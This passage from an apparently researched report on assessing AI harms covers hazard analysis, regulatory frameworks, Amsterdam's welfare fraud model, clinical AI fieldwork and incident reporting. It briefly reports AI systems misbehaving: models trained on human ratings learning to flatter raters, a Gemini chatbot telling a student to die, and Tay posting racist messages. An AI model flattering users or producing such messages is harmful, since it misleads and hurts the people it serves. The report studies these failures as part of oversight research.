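Finally, the hospital monitors the software in use. In the first three months it would see about 50 visits by sickle cell patients. Even if the risk is 1 in 100 per visit, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) that no dangerous case occurs in that time, so three months without one would be weak evidence that the software is safe. The hospital would learn more by counting how often nurses raise the software's rating for each group, because they do so more often than dangerous cases occur.

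### What hazard analysis adds

A list of harms compiled this way depends heavily on who is in the room. Safety engineers have more systematic methods.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers take each part of a system, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects. Traditionally, they rate each failure's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three numbers. This can rank grave harms too low, as the hospital's scoring did. In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

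FMEA works best when something breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for accidents that can happen when every part works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each instruction in the diagram, they consider four dangers:

- nobody gives the instruction when it is needed
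- someone gives it when it is unsafe
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or continues too long

They then look for circumstances that could produce each danger. In the triage example, a nurse might raise a patient's urgency while the doctors' screen still shows the old queue. The software worked and the nurse corrected the urgency, but the patient still waits. At Kenwood High School, analysts using STPA would have had to consider what happens if someone acts on an alert after missing its cancellation, though the district might not have changed its procedures.

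*From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports what 30 industry practitioners thought of both methods. They thought the methods could give useful structure to their assessments, but expected them to be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first reactions, so they don't show whether either method prevents harm from AI.

### Tools that suggest harms

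Researchers have also built software that helps people think of harms. AHA! (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines a list of affected people with a list of common AI faults and writes a short story about each combination. Crowdworkers and a language model then complete each story with a harm. Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) works while a developer is writing instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of similar incidents and a language model's suggestions for possible uses, affected people and harms.

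In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) tried to link particular kinds of bias to particular harms. They wrote 40 scenarios about biased systems for diagnosis or hiring, each from the viewpoint of someone such as a patient, applicant or developer. Participants picked up to two harms per scenario from a list based on the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares descriptions of new products with 2,034 past incidents from the AIAAIC collection. For a digital wallet, for example, the tool suggested a case in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. It then generates a scenario for the new product and suggests safeguards.

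| Tool | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | Nine responsible-AI professionals, in interviews | They found harms they thought they would have missed |
| Farsight | 42 people who build AI prototypes | They became better at identifying harms without help |
| ECHO | 251 students, mostly in science and technology, and GPT-4 | Expected harms varied with the type of bias in some settings |
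| RiskLens | 21 graduate students and researchers | They rated their revised risk plans higher on all 11 measures |

Farsight's result is the most useful because it concerns what people could do once they no longer had the tool. The RiskLens participants rated their own plans before and after using the tool, with no control group or independent judge, so the improvement may have come from spending another hour on the plan. One participant said the incidents made a decision "feel more defensible", which doesn't mean the decision was right.

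The evidence from ECHO is weaker. The harms that students chose differed between types of bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level in only one of eight settings. Tantalaki and colleagues used a looser 10 per cent threshold, which five settings met. The students had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm beforehand, and their answers show only which harms they expected.

Longer lists also take more work to review. AHA! produced 4,113 harms for five scenarios, and some of the professionals warned that it could replace imagining harms with the demanding task of reviewing them.

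None of the four studies measured whether a team made a better decision. Researchers could test this by giving teams early descriptions of products that later caused harm, and letting only some of the teams use a tool. Independent judges could then check whether each team chose a safeguard that would have prevented the harm. The products would have to be unfamiliar to the teams and absent from the language model's training data.

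### Who requires an assessment, and who checks it

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" covers most of the early steps in the triage example. ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, gives more detailed guidance on when to assess a system and what to record.

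Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire of about 100 questions, and the total score determines which of four levels the system falls into, with stricter rules at higher levels. Good answers about safeguards can reduce the score by 15 per cent. A system that scored 55 per cent of the maximum would then score about 47 per cent and move from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

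Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what specific risks it poses, what human oversight it will have, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

| Framework | Who must use it | Who checks |
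|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Nobody | Nobody outside the organisation, unless a customer insists |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Certifiers can check for an assessment process under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Expert reviewers from level II upwards, and the public, who can read the results |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of some credit and insurance systems | A regulator receives the results but does not approve them in advance |

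Article 27 does not apply to most private employers, even when they use high-risk hiring software. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more of public bodies.

The Article 27 duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or public services, to 2 December 2027. Article 27 is among the postponed rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect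 bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers, so a hospital or city had a weaker legal basis for checking whether the system it used was biased.

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical faults and business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in education mentioned the right to education. The interviews took place in 2024 and early 2025, before official guidance existed, so practice may have improved.

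FRA also found that some people disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. This matters because a provider can decide for itself that a system does only preparatory work and is therefore exempt from most of the rules. The agency supports self-assessment only alongside oversight by independent, well-funded bodies.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, so a needless investigation can harm applicants even if they eventually get the money. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the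 Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

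The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, criticised the algorithm and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for the project to end, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

No score can satisfy every definition of fairness, so Amsterdam had to pick one for its welfare fraud model. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that this choice affected which group the model was found to be biased against. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, so it was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's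 definition. But 40 per cent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so by another common definition it was biased against Dutch applicants.

In 2022 the city tested this model on earlier applications, without affecting the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Data scientists corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased too.

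From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on earlier applications | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, on earlier applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
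| Corrected model, in live use | Women and Dutch nationals |

In live use, the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports says that a higher threshold would have fixed this, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in 13 even if the model treated both sexes alike. A higher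 error rate would make chance a less likely explanation.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers. If the model had replaced them, the city could compare it only with caseworkers' earlier results.

### Success or failure?

Smart Check was arguably a success because the city stopped it. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city had promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens, and it did so within months. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, used its risk model for years. Stopping was a real choice, since Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to improve the model.

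Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats the project as a failure of the whole responsible AI approach, because Amsterdam had followed the standard advice and still put a biased system into use. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the idea was wrong from the start because past data cannot justify suspicion of an individual. The project cost roughly €535,000, which one council member would rather have spent on staff to contact people in person. Some applicants presumably faced investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

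The city deserves more credit for deciding to stop than for deciding to start. The bias tests did not predict the harm, and the successful correction gave the city false reassurance. The Participation Council was right to expect discrimination, though it did not say against whom. It also objected that the algorithm was out of proportion to the amount of fraud. No bias test could have answered that objection, because it did not depend on how the model performed.

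Stopping did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision." The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### Whether assessments reduce harm

In Amsterdam, an assessment led the city to abandon a system, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. There is very little direct evidence that assessments reduce harm from AI. Getting it would require comparing deployers that carried out assessments with similar ones that did not, using reliable records of harm from both.

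Relying on early results can be risky, as studies of surgical checklists show. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals after the province required checklists. Staff may have ticked the boxes without changing what they did. Ontario's death rate was also already only 0.71 per cent, which left less room for improvement.

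Assessments of AI could easily become paperwork in the same way, because the organisation that wants to use a system usually fills in the form. X's own risk reports, for example, left out Grok. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools, but lets them judge whether their tools are covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

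Even a poor assessment can be useful. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies will tend to shape the process to serve their own interests, but that regulators can still learn from the documents how companies make these decisions. A written assessment also makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had thought of a harm. That requires someone outside the company to be able to read the assessment, and FRA notes that the AI Act does not always require full publication.

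The number of assessments that led an organisation to change or reject a system would be a simple sign of whether they are more than paperwork. Regulators could collect that figure from the notifications they receive under Article 27. From December 2027, the article will require public employers, but not most private ones, to assess high-risk hiring software. Researchers could compare how rejection rates for different groups change in the two sectors, provided employers keep the data and share it.

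## What do social scientists, domain experts and affected people add?

The quality of an impact assessment depends on what the people doing it know. The engineers who build a triage tool may never have worked a night shift and may not know which descriptions disabled people find demeaning. Social scientists have methods for measuring disputed ideas and for observing people at work. Doctors, social workers and other domain experts can recognize a good decision in their field. Affected people know how bad decisions harm them. All this knowledge can help developers avoid the five traps that Selbst and colleagues describe, but only if somebody acts on it.

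### Measuring a demeaning stereotype

A provider that wants its chatbot to produce fewer demeaning stereotypes needs a way to count them, but people disagree about what qualifies as one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that social scientists have long faced the same problem when measuring ideas such as democracy and ideology. Their paper adapts a four-level framework from political science.

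| Level | Applied to "demeaning stereotype" |
|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by the phrase, about any social group |
| Defined concept | Generalisations that imply a group is worth less, identified by patterns such as comparing its members to animals, objects or a disease |
| Instrument | Guidelines, trained annotators who count each pattern, and a rule for adding up the counts |
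| Measurement | For example, 12 instances in 1,000 answers |

Most of the difficult choices come in writing the definition. It has to settle which groups to include and whether to count language that is demeaning but not a generalisation, or the reverse. A slur, for example, demeans a group without generalising about it, while "Women are caring" is a generalisation that many people would not find demeaning.

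*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture, and a poor definition can ruin it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a definition that omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Suppose chatbot A produces the listed patterns 12 times in 1,000 answers about disabled people and chatbot B produces them 30 times, so A looks better. If A also calls disabled people inspirational for doing ordinary things 60 times, and B does so five times, the totals become 72 and 35, and B looks better. More careful annotators could not have prevented the mistake, because they would still have counted only the patterns in the definition.

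The instrument can also fail when the definition is sound, for instance if a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total. Wallach and colleagues describe several checks that can expose either kind of failure. Evaluators can check that the scores are similar to those from another trusted measure of the same concept. They can also check that the scores differ from those of a measure of general hostility, because otherwise the instrument may only be detecting rudeness. Finally, they can consider what people will do with the scores. For example, a filter based on them might block a disabled user who wants help writing about insults they have received.

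StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, were built almost directly from loose definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who contributed to them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts as one. A model's score therefore partly reflects a mixture of the crowdworkers' own definitions. The American health score that used spending in place of medical need had the same weakness, with worse consequences.

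A written definition also lets people who can't read code join the argument. A disabled person can point out that a list is missing a pattern much more easily than they can object to a classifier. But the case for the framework rests on reasoning and examples. Nobody has shown that providers who use it release less harmful systems, and Wallach and colleagues accept that better measurements will not necessarily lead to better systems.

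### Eye screening in Thailand

Fieldwork can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model identified the eye disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

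For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics over eight months. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. In busy clinics with bad lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

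Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution from an engineer's point of view, and becomes a burden only when the patient has to lose a day's pay to travel. A laboratory test that leaves out unusable images would miss this problem. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the procedure as a result, so that eye specialists would review each rejected image with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

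The tool also had benefits. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with its help. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and found it 94.7 per cent accurate. The fieldwork gave the team a way to spare patients needless journeys, though it did not produce that accuracy.

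### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, combined fieldwork with a much larger comparison. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. Green means no concern, yellow means there is optional advice, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how watching and listening to clinicians changed the design of a decision support tool. An early version checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take the advice back. Another version showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. After launch, staff who shadowed clinicians found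 that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier tests had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. After the repairs and coaching, the share fell to 20 per cent. It stayed at about 40 per cent among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded warnings without showing them. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

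The doctors judged written records, however, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study and helped to analyse it. A randomised trial that enrolled patients from April to July 2025 tested whether they fared better with the same tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain the difference. Experts again rated the notes and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool.

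Fieldwork made the tool easier to use, and clinicians acted on more of its warnings, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often. Failures were rare in both groups, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI also asked more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to help improve ChatGPT's replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. They wrote ideal answers, rated replies and advised on detailed guides to good and bad model behaviour. For example, if a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a good reply acknowledges the fear without confirming the belief. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides and tested whether it did.

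The reported improvement in ChatGPT's replies was larger in OpenAI's own test than when clinicians graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable replies in the company's test of difficult conversations about psychosis rose from 27 to 92 per cent, which means bad replies fell by 89 per cent. The Star (2025) reported that clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer bad replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different conversations and different earlier models, so they don't measure the same change. Still, the clinicians' figure is the better guide to what a professional would notice.

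OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another about 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the middle of that range, 74 per cent, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the clinicians rejected fewer than half, they would agree more often by chance, and the figure would be less impressive.

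The larger difficulty is that OpenAI evaluated its own model. It chose the clinicians, wrote the final rules, selected the test conversations and decided which results to publish. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, the evaluation relied on the company's internal guides and on high-risk test prompts as well as real conversations. A model can learn to satisfy a mistaken guide. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over such conversations, which gives it reason both to improve the replies and to present the results favourably.

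The improvement may still be real, and the clinicians probably prevented some bad replies. In a more convincing test, outside clinicians would choose the conversations and grade replies without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers would also track what happened to users, because a reply a psychiatrist approves of may not help the person who reads it.

### The case for social workers

The clinicians could advise OpenAI but not overrule it. Yoo and colleagues, at the University of Michigan's school of social work, argue that social workers should hold jobs where they make the decisions, and their main example is product manager. Before helping a client, a social worker interviews them, observes their circumstances and agrees with them on what the problem is. A good product manager does much the same with users.

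A review of algorithms in American child welfare, cited by Yoo and colleagues, found that developers had concentrated on predicting risk and largely ignored caseworkers' knowledge and written case histories. This omission can matter a great deal, because a record might show that a mother missed three appointments while the caseworker's notes explain that her bus route had closed.

Some of the jobs they propose are with deployers, such as a county that decides whether to use a tool and on whom. England's health service already requires a comparable role. Both the makers of health software and the organisations using it must appoint a senior clinician accountable for the software's safety documents.

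The proposal is plausible, but no study has compared products managed by social workers with similar products managed by other people. A social worker in a technology company would face the same deadlines as everyone else, and Yoo and colleagues cite interviews in which even relatively powerful engineers could not resolve their ethical concerns.

### A food charity's algorithm

Affected people can change both what a system is for and how it works. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff chose which organisation received each donation, and a small share of them received most of the food.

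For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues invited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients for donations. Participants repeatedly chose between two possible recipients that differed in features such as local poverty, distance and how recently they had received a donation. The researchers turned each person's choices into a small model of their priorities. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients and gave them points by rank, and the algorithm recommended those with the most points in total.

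In tests on past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without making volunteers travel noticeably further. The participants decided how much extra travel a fairer distribution was worth, a question on which engineers have no special expertise. An engineer working alone might simply have minimised the distance.

This was a favourable case because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it. A welfare agency and the people it investigates share fewer goals. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the city's fraud model but could not stop the pilot.

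### Labour without influence

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 AI developers for *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022). Developers said they needed experts such as health workers and farmers, but often treated them as data collectors. Some described these workers as lazy or careless, and tried to get better data by monitoring them. Experts treated this way can end up labelling images without getting a chance to say that the categories are wrong.

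This is a strong objection to how developers use experts, but labelling can still be worthwhile. Yoo and colleagues describe researchers who employed young people formerly involved in gangs to help interpret social media posts. An outsider might mistake a quoted song lyric for a threat. Such knowledge is most useful when the people who have it can also change the labels.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation holds a few workshops with affected people to make a system look legitimate but keeps every important decision for itself. Participants give their time and ideas, often for little or no pay, and the organisation can later say it involved the community.

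One safeguard is to agree beforehand which decisions participants can change and whether they can stop the project. An organisation could also publish the advice it rejected and explain why. This would make it harder to pass off a consultation as consent, though it would not give participants power. If an organisation has already decided to go ahead whatever people say, it would be more honest not to consult them.

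### Disagreement, cost and delay

A developer may wonder why expert judgement deserves so much weight if experts disagree. In the Kenyan study, two doctors independently reviewed each of 1,387 visits. Korom and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how far the doctors agreed on whether the clinician had made an error. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, even though the doctors had received training and examples.

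Such disagreement is a serious problem when one doctor's opinion decides a case. It matters less in a comparison of thousands of visits, because random errors affect both groups and mostly make a real difference harder to detect. Disagreement can also be useful to a chatbot's provider. The provider should prevent replies that nearly all clinicians reject, but an even split shows that there may be no single right answer, which an average score would hide.

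Expertise also takes time and money. Wallach and colleagues reply that developers can use their framework without hiring a social scientist, and that outside advice is most valuable when they define a concept and when they check the results. More expertise makes sense where mistakes are serious. Eight months of fieldwork might be justified for a system that sends patients on needless journeys, but not for one that recommends the wrong film.

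Delay can also harm people, including Thai patients who wait ten weeks for a result. In the Thai and Kenyan studies, researchers reduced this harm by observing clinicians as they used the tools on real patients under supervision. That approach is harder to defend when a single error could be fatal or when people cannot refuse to take part.

### Experiments on human judgement

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell make a separate argument about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. The human ratings used in training depend on how a question is worded, what the raters know and how tired they are. A training method that would work with a perfect judge could therefore fail with real people, as happens when raters reward flattery.

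Irving and Askell were particularly interested in *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The method works only if true arguments tend to beat false ones in front of human judges. The language models of 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters. Psychologists and other social scientists know how to design such experiments, which would need no machine learning.

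Researchers have since run experiments of this kind, with mixed results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a hard reading question, and found that the arguments did not help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let people debate at greater length about a story the judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The details of a procedure can evidently decide whether human oversight works, which supports Irving and Askell's case for experiments. However, many disputes about harm have no agreed answer, unlike the reading questions in these studies.

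### Can language models stand in for people?

A developer can ask a language model to answer as a nurse, a psychiatrist or a disabled job applicant, and get a thousand replies in minutes for much less than it would cost to survey real people.

Some tests are encouraging. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (r = 0.85), although they tended to overstate their size. In the Kenyan study, two OpenAI models reviewed the same records as the doctors and generally agreed with them at least as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

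But the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5 per cent in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1 per cent in o3's, compared with 12.7 per cent in the doctors' ratings. The models may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape, though the study did not test this. A grader can therefore agree well with experts on individual cases and still overstate a product's benefit.

Models have done worse as substitutes for the public. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT the profiles of real American survey respondents and asked how warmly it felt towards various groups. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less. When the team used them to estimate how traits such as age or party were related to opinions, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people. In about a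 third of these cases, the relationship was reversed.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often answered more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members. Their answers were also less varied than people's. This is a serious defect in a search for harms, because an unusual answer may be the one that reveals a harm.

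Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these tests and may reproduce survey answers much better. They are already useful for drafting questions or listing obvious harms before a developer takes up other people's time. But developers can't learn from a model that the internet at a particular Thai clinic has been slow all morning unless someone has given it that information, and a simulated benefit claimant can't consent to or refuse an investigation on behalf of a real one.

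## Do developers and regulators learn from harms that have occurred?

Even with expert help, developers will miss some harms before release, so what they and regulators do after a harm occurs matters. Aviation is the usual model for learning from harms, and it inspired the AI Incident Database. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades, partly because airlines and manufacturers learn from one another's accidents.

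### What aviation has and AI lacks

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency independent of the industry and its regulator. Its specialists examine the wreckage and flight recorders, interview those involved, and publish their findings and recommendations. NASA runs a confidential scheme for reporting near misses. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an honest mistake.

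Public databases record AI failures, but they cover many industries, have no investigators of their own and rely on news articles. Richards and colleagues explain that these articles rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that no system for reporting near misses in AI is in wide use. Such a system could have collected the false weapons alerts that reached Baltimore County school staff before police handcuffed Taki Allen.

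AI failures are investigated in fields that already have investigators. After a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, in 2018, transport authorities published detailed reports. The researcher Carl Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

### How companies respond

In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging reports that contained a public response from the developer or deployer, hoping to collect details that news articles leave out. By March 2025, only 48 of the 962 incidents had a report with this tag. Richards and colleagues read all 163 tagged reports and found that five were official, proactive statements from a responsible party. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator.

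These replies often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had provided the articles. Epic likewise said hospitals could adjust its sepsis model themselves.

The five official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another was the first "field incident report" from the operator of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to improve but, according to Richards and colleagues, did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

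Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses, even though it was clear who was responsible. One reason is that companies seldom had to respond. Of seven such cases in which users were harmed and a response was recorded, three involved authorities using existing laws, such as data protection law. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature.

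Bad publicity alone may not put enough pressure on a very large company, especially when the victims are individual users. Microsoft responded to Tay with a blog post, but when a later incident harmed an organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month. This is only one comparison, and the two incidents were years apart. Companies may also worry that a frank explanation will be used against them in court.

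A company can fix a fault without announcing it, so the lack of a public response doesn't prove that it learned nothing. However, other developers can't learn from the fix if they don't know about it.

### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their *material* risks in their filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can be sued for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that AI systems have caused.

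The team collected 9,001 incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents. Language models labelled each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, with one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. A human coder checked samples and largely agreed with the labels. For 1,901 incidents, the team could compare the company's filings in force before the incident with its next regular filing.

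| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50%) |

In November 2024, Gemini, a chatbot from Google's parent company Alphabet, told a student to die. Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

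How often companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share of incidents with the risk type disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 58% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 36–45%, depending on the type |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 2% |

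Investors' interests plausibly explain which risks companies disclose. If a driver-assistance system causes a crash, the manufacturer may face a recall, a lawsuit and lost sales, and investors want to know about that. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 per cent of its incidents. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can also sue or complain to a regulator, though many victims never do. Disinformation harms the public broadly, so often nobody has a claim against the company. The size of the loss relative to the company also matters, because an injury to one warehouse worker makes no visible difference to Amazon's profits. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents.

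The team checked whether the pattern could arise because some companies disclose more types of risk than others. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and counted the matches again. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 29 per cent of social system harms in the shuffled data, compared with 1 per cent in the real data, so chance is a poor explanation. But the team could not see what each incident cost the company, so some firms may have left out risks that were material.

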